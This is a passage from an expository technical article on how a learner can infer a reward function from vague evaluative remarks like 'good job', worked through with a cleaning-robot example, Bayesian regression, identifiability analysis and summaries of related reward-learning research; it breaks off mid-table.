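# Inferring reward from vague evaluative feedback in natural language

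## What vague evaluative feedback is and why it is hard to learn from

Evaluative feedback is a judgement of how good some behaviour was, such as "good job" or "not great", that doesn't name the feature the speaker liked or a better action. People often give it to children, colleagues and dogs, and now also to robots and chatbots. Inferring reward from it means working out from the remark what the speaker values, precisely enough for a machine to act on later. The problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns behaviour that earns a high numerical reward. It also draws on the study of how people choose their words.

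A cleaning robot tidies the desk and finishes quickly, without vacuuming, and its owner says "good job". The owner may care about the desk and not the time it took, may have a call in five minutes and be glad to have the room back, or may value both. Any of these would explain the remark, but they call for different behaviour next time.

### One remark, several rewards

A reward function is a rule that gives each behaviour a number for how much the person wants it. It is usually calculated from features, which are measurable properties of behaviour that may affect the reward. The cleaning robot's three features are tidying the desk, finishing quickly and using the vacuum. A trajectory is one complete stretch of behaviour, here the whole afternoon run, and its feature counts are the number of times each feature occurred in it. The robot tidied one desk, finished quickly and did not use the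 vacuum, so the counts for this run are f = (1, 1, 0). If it had tidied two desks, the first entry would be 2.

The weights, written w, are numbers for how much each feature adds to the reward or takes from it. Multiply each weight by its count, add up the results, and the total is the reward for the run:

R = w·f

The robot does not know w. What it can do is hold several candidates in mind and shift its confidence between them as remarks come in. Its probabilities before a remark are the prior, those afterwards the posterior, and Bayes' rule connects them:

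P(w | remark) = P(remark | w) × P(w) / P(remark)

Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to four candidates. Suppose also that the owner says "good job" after 90% of runs worth 2 and, out of politeness, after 30% of runs worth nothing.

| What the owner cares about | Weights (desk, speed, vacuum) | Reward for this run | Prior | Chance of "good job" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
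| Desk only | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| Speed only | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| Desk and speed | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| Vacuuming only | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 25% | 30% | 10% |

The probability of vacuuming-only has fallen by more than half, but the remark hasn't helped the robot distinguish among the other three hypotheses. The remark was equally likely under all three, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If the robot had initially assigned desk-only twice the probability of speed-only, it would still do so.

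The linear formula assumes that features add up without interacting, so it can't represent an owner who likes vacuuming only after the desk is clear. An engineer can fix this by adding a fourth feature, "vacuumed after tidying", but the robot then has another weight to learn. The formula also gives a second tidied desk exactly as much reward as the first. Somebody also has to choose the features in advance. If the owner was pleased that the robot kept clear of the sleeping cat, no setting of the three weights can express that, and the robot will wrongly conclude that the owner liked the tidy desk or the speed. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, warn that badly chosen features can lead to unsafe behaviour. Much of the field accepts these assumptions anyway, because the formula reduces a person's wishes to a short list of numbers.

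### Evaluative, imperative and descriptive feedback

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) sorts what teachers say into three forms. Evaluative feedback ("good job") is a judgement of what the learner just did. Imperative feedback ("you should have vacuumed the hall") names an action the learner should have taken. Descriptive feedback ("I like a tidy desk") names a feature and marks it as good or bad. If the cleaning robot's owner had said "I like a tidy desk", the robot could have ruled out speed-only and vacuuming-only at once.

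*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) divides feedback more finely, into six types, including numerical ratings, comparisons between two behaviours, demonstrations and corrections. A rating is the most similar to "good job" because it also judges what happened, but with a number instead of words.

Machines would learn more easily if people mostly gave descriptive feedback, but in a study by Sumers and colleagues, people gave evaluative feedback more often. The study paired 208 people in an online game. One player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes whose value only the other player, the teacher, could see. After each of ten rounds, the teacher could type any message. Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive in 34% and imperative in 6%. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and shift to praise alone as their partners improved.

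People can have decent reasons for giving vague feedback. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that a trainer sometimes knows that an agent did well or badly but can't work out why. Such a trainer can still say "good". Vague feedback is also useful to a machine, and evaluations of many different runs together provide more information than an evaluation of one. When Sumers and colleagues gave their best artificial learner only evaluative remarks, it averaged 50.4% of the highest possible score over ten updates, compared with 58.2% when given only descriptive remarks.

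Conversations with chatbots contain a different mix of feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations turn by turn and found that praise was rare and complaints were common, especially later on. Some complaints include a correction, while others only indicate that the model got something wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, make the same distinction by generating artificial complaints that explain how to fix the answer, identify the problem, or state only that the answer is wrong, which is equivalent to saying "not great".

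### What the remark leaves open

"Good job" is vague in more than one way, and it helps to keep the ways apart, because they have different cures.

The robot may not know which behaviour the owner means. The remark could cover the last thirty seconds, the afternoon's run or the whole week. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes feedback on a single step, on a segment and on a full episode. Fast actions make the problem worse. Knox and Stone judge that people can label individual actions when they are several seconds apart, but not when several occur each second. The problem also arises at a slower pace, as it did with Cobot, a program in the text-based online community LambdaMOO that learned from its users' approval. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, in *Cobot*, credited each reward to the latest action the program had taken on its own initiative.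 Users sometimes meant the reward for one of its replies to them, which the learning algorithm could not detect.

Even when it is clear which behaviour the feedback refers to, it may be unclear which feature of that behaviour the speaker means. This is the vagueness in the table above, and it affects instructions as well. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) considers a driver who nudges the wheel of a semi-autonomous car near a puddle and a traffic cone and says "Stay away!". The driver doesn't specify which to avoid, as "Stay away from cones" would. Hwang and colleagues have a robot arm carry a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, in a task with five features. If each feature can be wanted, unwanted or irrelevant, there are 242 distinct preferences. The same count for the cleaning robot gives 26. Nine of those give the afternoon's run a value above zero, and the nine include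 preferences for the vacuum, against it and indifferent to it.

In a study of chat logs, Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. When they read these requests, they saw that users often praise a model for complying when it should have refused. A system that interprets "great job" in these cases as praise for the quality of the answer attributes the praise to the wrong feature, since the user was praising the model's compliance. Identifying the right feature would show what the user wanted, but not whether a model should provide it.

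*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much harder learning becomes when feedback leaves out what was good or bad. In one puzzle, the learner must find a hidden sequence of correct reasoning steps from text feedback alone, without seeing its reward. The paper measures difficulty as the longest series of attempts in which, at every new attempt, two hypotheses that fit all the earlier feedback still disagree about the reward. With four steps and ten possibilities for each, this measure is on the order of 10,000 if the feedback is only whether the whole answer is right. It falls to about 40 if the feedback identifies the first wrong step, and to about 4 if it corrects that step. The cleaning robot's problem is much easier, with three weights to learn and rewards that add up, but more specific feedback reduces the difficulty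 there too.

Finally, it is hard to tell how strong a judgement is from its wording. Sumers and colleagues ran their teachers' messages through an off-the-shelf program that scores how positive a text is, and after rescaling got +17 for "Keep it up excellent" and −10 for "Not a good move". Such a program doesn't account for who wrote the words. "Not bad" may be the highest praise a reserved owner gives, while an effusive one uses "great" freely. Knox and Stone also suspect, though they had not tested it, that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves. If so, the same words stand for better behaviour later in training.

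The strength of a preference matters when a run has both features the owner likes and features the owner dislikes. For example, an owner with weights (2, 0, −5) and another with (20, 0, −5) both like a tidy desk and dislike the noise of the vacuum. A slow run that tidies the desk and uses the vacuum is worth −3 to the first owner and 15 to the second.

### Why a verdict on one run is not enough

Remembering that the afternoon's run was good helps the robot only when it can repeat that run. Suppose that the next day the desk is buried in paper, so the robot can either tidy it slowly, f = (1, 0, 0), or finish quickly and leave it alone, f = (0, 1, 0). Nobody has commented on either option. An owner who cares only about the desk values the slow run at 2 and the quick one at 0, an owner who cares only about speed values them at 0 and 2, and an owner with weights (1, 1, 0) is indifferent. The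 robot needs to know the owner's weights to choose between these runs, because the stored verdict is about a different one.

The usual argument for learning the reward is that it carries over to new situations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a booking assistant. "I'd like the JetBlue flight" identifies one flight today, but tomorrow's list will be different, so the assistant needs to know whether the user cared about the airline or the price.

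Knowing the reward is more useful the longer a machine must act without guidance. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated a guide who teaches a forager to pick mushrooms, either by naming one to pick or by describing what a feature is worth. When only the current patch counted, naming a mushroom earned the maximum average reward. As the number of future patches grew, describing feature values did better.

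The main alternative to inferring the reward is to predict approval directly. Knox and Stone built a framework called TAMER that learns how a trainer reacts to each action in each situation, then takes the action it expects the trainer to like most. It generalises to new situations, and lay people trained it successfully. That may well be enough for a robot whose owner is usually in the room. But predicted approval reflects the trainer's moods and rising standards as well as their wishes. The case for inferring the reward is strongest when a robot works alone for a week, with nobody to correct it.

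### From reward buttons to free language

Research on learning from human approval started with signals simpler than sentences. Between May and October 2000, Cobot collected 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 LambdaMOO users. Users could give explicit "reward" and "punish" commands or use the community's ordinary gestures, such as "hug" and "spank". Isbell and colleagues assigned smaller numbers to the gestures than to the commands. In 2009, TAMER accepted any feedback its designers could convert into a number, including spoken "good" and "bad".

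A separate line of work, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from observed behaviour so that engineers don't have to write one by hand (Arora and Doshi, 2018). Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and found that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, which they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assumed a reward that is linear in known features, the form used for the cleaning robot above. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) computed a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single answer, combining prior knowledge with the evidence of an expert's actions.

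Earlier systems mostly treated language as commands, which they carried out and then discarded. In 2020 Sumers and colleagues combined the two lines of research by letting teachers type whatever they chose and fitting the reward weights that best explained the tone of their messages. Lin and colleagues then treated the speaker's choice of words as evidence of their preferences, since a speaker can call the same flight "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight".

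More recent systems tend to deal with vagueness by adding a second signal. Abi Nader and colleagues combine the driver's words with the nudge of the wheel, and Hwang and colleagues combine an instruction with a demonstration. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) collects people's reasons along with their choice between two behaviours, because the choice alone carries at most one bit of information. These remedies are sensible when a second signal exists, but the owner who says "good job" from the doorway and leaves has supplied only words.

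The robot then has only those words and its record of the run to work with. It must turn "good job" into evidence about the weights, determine which weights such evidence could ever distinguish, and measure how much each remark narrows the possibilities. That takes a model of how this owner chooses words, which must also cover a flat "okay" and the days when the owner says nothing. When the feedback can't distinguish between weights, the result depends on the prior, so the choice of prior needs to be justified. The robot also needs a way to act sensibly on a partly known reward in situations the owner never had in mind. Inverse reward design offers one by treating a stated reward as evidence about the intended one. Finally, someone must check whether the inferred reward is the owner's.

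## Turning an evaluative remark into evidence about reward

To learn from "good job", the robot needs to know how pleased the owner was and with which parts of the run. Sumers and colleagues give each remark a numerical sentiment score and a list of the target features it applies to. A regression then finds the weights that best explain the scores. Later researchers have replaced the tools for each step, and some doubt that remarks should be converted to numbers.

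### From a remark to a score and its target

People often type several sentences together, so the procedure first splits each message at its punctuation marks and treats each piece as a separate remark. VADER, a rule-based program designed for social media posts, gives each piece a score between −1 and 1. Sumers and colleagues multiplied that score by 30, the value that worked best among several they tried.

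The learner must then decide whether the remark is evaluative, imperative or descriptive, since each form refers to different features. The researchers labelled 685 remarks from pilot games and trained a classifier on their words and word pairs. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed and mistaken labels, was 0.86 out of a possible 1.

An evaluative remark names nothing, so the procedure applies it to everything the learner did: its target is the feature counts of the whole trajectory. An imperative remark applies to the action the speaker wished for, and a descriptive remark applies to the features it mentions. For the afternoon when the robot tidied the desk quickly and left the vacuum alone, the targets would be these:

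| Remark | Form | Target f (desk, speed, vacuum) |
|---|---|---|
| "Good job" | Evaluative | (1, 1, 0) |
| "You should have vacuumed" | Imperative | (0, 0, 1) |
| "I like a tidy desk" | Descriptive | (1, 0, 0) |

Misclassifying a remark gives credit to the wrong feature. Suppose the robot finishes quickly without touching the desk, and the owner says pointedly, "I like a tidy desk". If the classifier labels this as praise for the run, the robot raises the weight on speed, the only thing it did well. Splitting feedback at punctuation also causes errors. "Good job, but you forgot the desk" becomes two remarks, and "good job" then counts as praise for the whole run. Similarly, "Great! Perfect! Well done!" becomes three pieces of evidence instead of one, although it expresses a single opinion.

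The last step is Bayesian linear regression. It assumes that the sentiment score s is the reward of the target features plus random noise:

s ~ N(w·f, σ²)

The score follows a bell curve centred on w·f, with variance σ². The noise has to account for everything that makes the tone differ from the reward, including the owner's mood and the scoring program's errors. The learner also starts with a bell curve over each weight, which makes the arithmetic easy because the posterior is then another bell curve with a new centre and spread.

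### Two runs of the cleaning robot

Let each of the robot's three weights start with mean 0 and variance 4, and let the noise variance be 1. After each remark the robot compares the score with the one it expected and moves its weights in proportion to the surprise:

new w = old w + g × (s − old w·f), where g = Σf / (f·Σf + σ²)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how uncertain the robot is about each weight and how its errors in different weights are correlated. The vector g determines how much each weight changes per point of surprise.

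On the first afternoon f = (1, 1, 0), and the owner's "good job" scores +3. The robot expected 0, so the surprise is 3. For the desk and speed, g is 4/(4 + 4 + 1), or 4/9, so each weight rises to 1.33. Together they account for 2.67 of the 3 points, and the robot attributes the rest to noise. The robot didn't take out the vacuum, so the vacuum's weight doesn't change.

On the second afternoon the robot tidies the desk and vacuums, doing both slowly, so f = (1, 0, 1). The owner says "not great", which scores −1. The robot expected +1.33 because of the desk, so the surprise is −2.33.

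| | Desk | Speed | Vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weight at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After "good job" (+3) | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 |
| After "not great" (−1) | 0.62 | 1.91 | −1.29 |
| Standard deviation at the end | 1.24 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

The vacuum's weight changes more than the desk's because it was more uncertain. Its variance was still 4, while the first remark had reduced the desk's to 2.22. Surprising feedback changes a weight less when earlier feedback has already reduced its variance.

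The weight on speed rises even though the robot wasn't quick on the second afternoon, because the robot learned from the first remark that the desk and speed were together worth about 3, but not how to divide the 3 between them. From then on, anything that lowers the estimate for the desk raises the estimate for speed. If the owner cares less about the desk than the robot thought, speed must account for more of that "good job". The order of the remarks doesn't matter, so a robot that heard "not great" first would end with the same three numbers.

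The credit was split evenly on the first afternoon because the starting variances and the counts were equal, not because of anything the owner said. If the robot had tidied two desks, f would have been (2, 1, 0), and the desk would have received twice as much credit as speed (1.14 versus 0.57).

These estimates can guide a choice about runs the owner has never judged. When the desk is covered in paper and the robot must either tidy it slowly or finish quickly and leave it, the quick run now has the higher expected reward, 1.91 against 0.62. The robot shouldn't be very confident, though. Its posterior gives only about a 70% chance that this owner values speed above a tidy desk, and owners with weights (2, 1, −3) and (0, 3, −1) would both have matched the two scores exactly.

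The original work let each remark count for more. Sumers and colleagues gave each weight a starting variance of 25 and the score a noise variance of only 0.5, so a single remark could move the estimate almost all the way to the value the score implied. "Keep it up excellent" scored +17, so after a run with only one kind of feature, it would put that feature's weight at 16.7, although no object in their game was worth more than 10. This was acceptable because they judged the learner on the objects it chose, and those choices depend more on the ranking of the weights than on their size. A robot that needs to know when to ask for help would need a more realistic noise variance.

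They also rescaled the target features so that the entries of f added up to 1. A score then reflects the average worth of the features in a run instead of their total. This fits the way people praise, since hardly anyone gives twice as much praise for two tidy desks as for one. But it departs from the formula R = w·f, under which a second tidy desk doubles the reward. A learner that uses both must account for the different scales of its scores and rewards.

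### What happened when people taught the learner

The evidence for this procedure comes from a study Sumers and colleagues published in 2021, in which 104 teacher-learner pairs played a shape-collecting game. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer towards one corner of a field of 20 objects and collect what they could, and there were 124 possible hauls to choose from. In the teacher's key, which came in 36 versions, an object's colour showed whether it was good or bad and its shape showed how much it was worth.

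Teachers moved from description to praise as learners improved, which educational researchers call scaffolding. When learners did badly on the sixth level, their teachers went back to describing. For a robot, this means that vague praise tends to arrive when the behaviour is already roughly right, so it confirms more than it corrects. The estimate that 63% of rounds contained evaluative feedback comes from the same automatic classifier that the learner uses, so it is subject to the classifier's errors. The researchers also kept the messages from pairs who got along badly, in which some teachers vented their frustration and others had misunderstood the task.

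The paper calls the procedure described above the literal model because it takes each remark at face value. For comparison, the researchers trained a small neural network, the inference network, to predict the teacher's reward directly from a message and a trajectory. It averages numerical representations of the words, adds the feature counts, and outputs nine estimated values. Averaging discards word order, so the network can't distinguish "pink, not yellow" from "yellow, not pink".

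The researchers removed surplus high-scoring rounds, which would have taught the network to expect praise, and had 388 rounds left for training. They created more training examples from these by swapping colours and shapes consistently in both the messages and the trajectories. The network learned to apply praise to the features of the last run without any instruction about forms of feedback, as the literal model is designed to do. It handled negative descriptions such as "yellow is bad" poorly, because teachers rarely gave them.

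The researchers tested both learners on replayed messages from the human pairs, then recruited 148 more people to teach artificial learners live. The scores are percentages of the highest possible reward, averaged over ten rounds.

| Learner | Replayed messages | Live teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal model | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Inference network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Human learner | – | 44.3 |

Live teachers could respond to the artificial learner's mistakes, and the advantage of live teaching grew over successive rounds. The difference between the literal model and the network could be due to chance. The network did better than the literal model when its messages came from many teachers at once, so the habits of individual teachers may have hurt its performance. A version of the literal model with added assumptions about what speakers leave unsaid scored 42.8.

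The human figure depends on more than what the words alone can teach. Both players saw the score after each round, so a human learner who read "good job" also knew the score it referred to. The artificial learners had only the remark. On the other hand, people had to steer with the arrow keys against the clock, while the programs simply selected a haul. The comparison supports the modest conclusion that in 2021, a word list and a regression could recover a useful part of a stranger's preferences from ordinary chat, in a game with few features and obvious names for them.

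### Language models as scorers

VADER and hand-written word lists are now outdated for this purpose. The survey *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) describes a move towards large language models that update a learner's reward function directly from what people say.

*From Memory to Skills* (2026), on agents that carry out long tasks, prompts a language model to turn a user's words into reward when the task has no numerical reward of its own. The model is instructed to score goal achievement, process quality and user satisfaction separately, and to judge goal achievement by what the user wanted in the end, since people change their minds during a conversation. Separating the goal from the tone improves on a single sentiment score. But the prompt gives full marks for satisfaction when a user says thanks or accepts the result and closes the conversation, which polite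 people also do after a mediocre answer.

A robot can't learn from a remark it doesn't recognise as feedback, however good its regression is, and recognising feedback is harder than it sounds. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to label every user turn in real conversations as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither. It was right 55% of the time, up from 30% with an earlier prompt, but found only 36% of the turns that contained feedback. Human annotators reached substantial agreement on the same task. Today's models are much stronger, so these figures probably understate what a current system can do.

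Language models can also do the grounding, the step that connects words to features. In the system that Abi Nader and colleagues built for cars and robot arms, one call to a language model picks out the features that a remark concerns. Another call proposes a change to the weight of each and states how precisely the words specify that change. The system treats the proposal as a noisy measurement, with less noise when the stated confidence is high. If the person gives no physical correction, the share of the proposed change that it adopts for each weight is

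1 / (1 + language variance / prior variance)

If the prior variance is 1, a confident reading of a remark, with variance 0.1, moves the estimated weight 91% of the way from the prior mean to the value read from the remark. A doubtful reading, with variance 9, moves it 10% of the way.

This changes how the credit is divided. Sumers and colleagues give the regression one score for the whole run, and the regression divides it among the weights. Abi Nader and colleagues have the language model propose a separate number for each weight. That works well for "Stay away from cones". But nothing in "good job" favours the desk over speed, so an uneven division would reflect what the language model assumes about owners in general. That assumption may be sensible, but it belongs in the prior, where an engineer can see it. Otherwise the robot may count it as new evidence every time the owner says "good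 job".

The system also depends on stated confidence being well calibrated, which Abi Nader and colleagues leave as an open problem. They tested the system with 15 non-expert drivers, who often phrased things indirectly, for example by asking the car to move to the right lane when their concern was a cone. The full system learned the intended behaviour more accurately than a version that updated from language alone, even though that version was also given the driver's wheel movements as context. Removing this context from the language model's prompt made its interpretations worse. The owner in the doorway can't provide a physical correction of this kind, but the record of the run can supply some of the missing context, so any scorer for "good job" should at least be given that record.

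### Whether to use a number at all

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) contrasts methods that translate verbal feedback into a reward function with methods that train a model on the feedback itself. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much of the feedback's wording they keep, from training on complete critiques to reducing a judgement between two answers to a single number.

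*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case against turning feedback into a scalar reward, which is a single number. Its main objection is that this loses information. One critique might call an answer redundant but correct, while another calls an answer compact but full of typos. Both could become 0.8, even though the two answers need different fixes. The paper adds that mixed or emotional remarks have no obvious number, and that scores from easy and hard tasks don't share a scale.

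Their alternative is a feedback-conditional policy. They collect answers from a language model, attach a verbal critique to each, and train the model to produce the answer when it sees the task together with the critique. Afterwards a user can place a flattering critique in front of a new task, and the model produces the kind of answer that would deserve it. In symbols, the trained model aims at

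P(answer | task, remark) ∝ P(answer | task) × P(remark | task, answer)

The method starts from the answers the model would already give and favours those most likely to draw the remark. In a further stage, the model answers new tasks conditioned on flattering critiques, receives new critiques of those answers, and trains on the new critiques.

Learning from the words of remarks is attractive because a robot can combine parts of different ones. Suppose the owner tells the robot "tidy, but slow" on Monday and "quick, but you left the desk" on Tuesday. A robot that had learned from the words could respond to a request for a tidy and quick run, even if no run had ever been praised as both. It could not do this if each remark had been reduced to a score of 0.5, because the scores would not record what the owner liked about each run.

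On five sets of mathematics problems, the method averaged 38.7%, up from 27.0% for the untrained model. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that used numerical scores from the same critic, reached 38.4%. On general reasoning, the method reached 47.8%, compared with 47.5% for the best method that used scores. Keeping the feedback in words was therefore viable, but it was barely more accurate than using scores on these tests. It also made the quality of the model's answers controllable. On one set of problems, the model got 68.5% right when asked for an answer deserving full praise and 17.1% when asked for one deserving contempt.

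Luo and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-nano, as the critic, and still relied on its numerical scores to select the flattering critiques. They also picked one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem for the initial training. Praise for brevity caused a separate problem. The model being trained wrote shorter answers, received more praise for being concise, and shortened them again until training became unstable, so the researchers had to filter out remarks about length.

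### When the remark is only "good"

The information-loss argument applies only to remarks that contain specific detail. Converting the critique about typos to a score of 0.8 discards the mention of typos. "Good job" has no such detail, so the choice of method matters little, as the formula above shows.

The owner who cares only about the desk says "good job" after 90% of runs worth 2 and 30% of runs worth nothing. By default, the robot tidies slowly, finishes quickly without tidying, or tidies and finishes quickly, each a third of the time. When it is asked for a run that would earn a "good job", the proportions become 43%, 14% and 43%. The remark affects each run only through the chance that the run would earn those words. That chance is a number between 0 and 1, so the method is in effect using a scalar reward. Luo and colleagues derive this connection. Their target policy maximises the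 logarithm of that chance, with a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. If correct answers always earn praise and incorrect ones never do, this becomes ordinary learning from a reward of 1 or 0.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a closely related experiment in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. A language model answers a problem, receives a critique from a stronger model and tries again. The researchers then train it to give the improved answer on its first attempt, without a critique. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, the trained model solved 80% of problems, compared with 37% for training on numerical rewards alone. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the gain was much smaller, from 53% to 55%.

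They then replaced every critique with a sentence that said only whether the previous answer was correct. Results were clearly worse than with full critiques on both kinds of problem. A model told only that its answer was wrong has little to guide its second attempt, so there is less improvement for training to pass on. These verdicts were also in natural language, so the useful information in the full critiques was in their explanations.

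Full critiques can also fail to help. When Song and colleagues used standard reinforcement learning over both attempts, without training the model to reproduce its improved answers, the critiques made little difference to its first attempts on the logic puzzles. Liu and colleagues had mixed results with complaints from real users. They asked a stronger model to rewrite the unsatisfactory answers, either with the complaint in view or from the original request alone, and trained smaller models on the results. Showing the stronger model the complaint raised one smaller model's score on short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10, but lowered its score on longer, more detailed requests from 28.0 to 23.4. On those longer requests, training the same smaller model on approval and disapproval alone did no better than leaving it untrained.

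Luo and colleagues come closest to everyday praise when they compare critiques in the style of a professional reviewer with those in the style of an ordinary user. The model trained with user-style feedback scored 32.8% on the mathematics problems, 2.5 points below the one trained with reviewer-style feedback and well above the untrained model. But their simulated users gave more detail than most owners of cleaning robots do. For example, a typical favourable comment called the answer "concise and easy to follow", which names two features.

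When an owner says only "good job", reducing the remark to a number loses little information. The regression then produces explicit weights that the robot can apply to tomorrow's desk, with a spread that shows how uncertain they are. A feedback-conditional policy makes more sense when nobody can list the features in advance, as with essays or conversation, and when people usually say more than "good". Many owners will give both brief and detailed feedback in the same week, so a sensible system would keep the original message beside the score. Otherwise, "good job, the desk looks great" would be recorded only as another +3.

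Even a one-word remark loses some information when it is turned into a number, because a single noise variance treats a muttered "good" as being as reliable as an emphatic one. Tayal and colleagues suggest that rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of how much a compressed signal can preserve, might show when a number can adequately replace a critique. A simpler option for "good job" is to apply Bayes' rule to the words themselves, as in the table of four candidate owners. The robot then needs an estimate of how often this owner says "good job" after runs of different worth.

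## Checking which rewards the remarks can tell apart

A regression returns a number for every weight, even if the owner's remarks had no bearing on it. After two afternoons the robot estimates 0.62 for the desk, 1.91 for speed and −1.29 for the vacuum. Each estimate depends partly on the owner's remarks and partly on the bell curves the robot started with, and the number alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the robot can work out, before hearing more remarks, which parts of the reward are identifiable.

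### What two runs leave open

The first remark was evidence only about the sum of the desk and speed weights, and the second only about the sum of the desk and vacuum weights. Raising the desk weight by 2 and lowering the other two by 2 each leaves both sums unchanged. The two owners who matched both scores exactly, with weights (0, 3, −1) and (2, 1, −3), differ in this way, so we could never tell them apart by repeating the runs.

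The change from one owner to the other points along (1, −1, −1)/√3, where dividing by √3 makes the length 1. The table shows the robot's variance in this direction and in two others at right angles to it.

| Direction | At the start | After two remarks | After 100 remarks on each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1)/√6 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| (0, 1, −1)/√2 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.010 |
| (1, −1, −1)/√3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

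The robot has learned nothing along the direction (1, −1, −1)/√3. The variance there is still the prior's 4, and the mean is still the prior's 0, since desk minus speed minus vacuum is 0.62 − 1.91 + 1.29 = 0.

If the owner kept giving the same scores for the same two runs, the estimates would settle at 0.67, 2.33 and −1.67, but the standard deviation of each weight would never fall below 1.15. The robot's confidence that this owner values speed above a tidy desk would start at about 70% and level off at about 76%.

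Remarks can determine a run's worth only if its feature counts are a linear combination of the counts from runs the owner has judged. The number of linearly independent count vectors among those judged runs is their rank. Here the rank is 2 and there are three weights, so the remarks leave one direction in the space of weights undetermined. Subtracting the second run from the first gives (0, 1, −1), so with enough remarks the robot could learn that speed is worth 4 more than vacuuming, even though the owner never compared the two. But no combination of the two runs gives desk minus speed, which the robot needs when the desk is buried in paper.

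Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a similar result for whole environments. They assume a linear reward and unlimited, error-free feedback, and show that what a learner can find out depends on how the feature counts of possible runs differ. If a second environment allows a difference that the first doesn't, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first but conflicts with feedback from the second. For example, if the vacuum is always locked in a cupboard, the owner's comments give the robot no evidence about vacuuming, however many there are.

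### The generous owner

So far the owner's scores have been honest apart from random noise. Suppose the owner also adds a constant b to every score, out of kindness or habit. If every run has exactly two of the three features, adding b/2 to each feature's weight also raises the worth of every run by b, so the robot can't tell a generous owner from one who likes all three features more.

The table compares an honest owner with weights (2, 1, −3) to a generous one with weights (0, −1, −5) who adds 4 to everything.

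| Run | f | Honest owner's score | Real worth to the generous owner | Generous owner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk, quickly | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Desk and vacuum | (1, 0, 1) | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| Vacuum, quickly | (0, 1, 1) | −2 | −6 | −2 |
| Desk only, slowly | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Stay in the dock | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The two owners give identical scores to all three runs with two features. A robot that mistakes the generous owner for the honest one will still rank those runs correctly and get the gaps between them right. But the ranking is reliable only among runs with the same number of features, so the robot will clean quickly on an afternoon when this owner would rather it had stayed in the dock, and hurry over the desk when the owner would prefer it to take its time.

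An engineer can add b to the regression as a fourth weight, attached to a feature that equals 1 in every run. This helps only if the owner also judges some runs that have none, one, or all three of the other features.

The robot also can't tell an enthusiastic owner who doubles every score from one whose weights are all twice as large. This doesn't change the robot's choice between runs, but it matters when the robot weighs the reward against something measured on a separate scale, such as how much a question would bother the owner.

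### When leftover ambiguity is harmless

The robot doesn't need to resolve every ambiguity, since many make no difference to what it does. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a test. Let D(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and sort all rewards into groups that produce the same data. Even with infinite data, a learner can only find the right group. Let T(R) be whatever the learner will compute from the reward, such as the best run for tomorrow. The ambiguity is harmless for that task if

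D(R₁) = D(R₂) implies T(R₁) = T(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. After enough remarks on the robot's two runs, every owner in the group values speed 4 points above vacuuming. If tomorrow's choice is between finishing quickly and vacuuming slowly, the robot can choose correctly without knowing which of these owners it has. If the choice is between the desk and speed, the group contains owners who disagree.

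Skalse and colleagues then work out the groups for common kinds of feedback. They consider rewards attached to each step, with no features to tie the steps together, which gives the reward more room to vary. The most important freedom is potential shaping. It pays a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back on leaving:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the action a leads from situation s to situation s′, Φ is the bonus for a situation, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. Over a complete run, all the bonuses cancel except the one for the starting situation. If every starting situation has the same bonus, shaping changes the total reward of every complete run by the same constant, as the generous owner does.

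| Feedback, in unlimited amounts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
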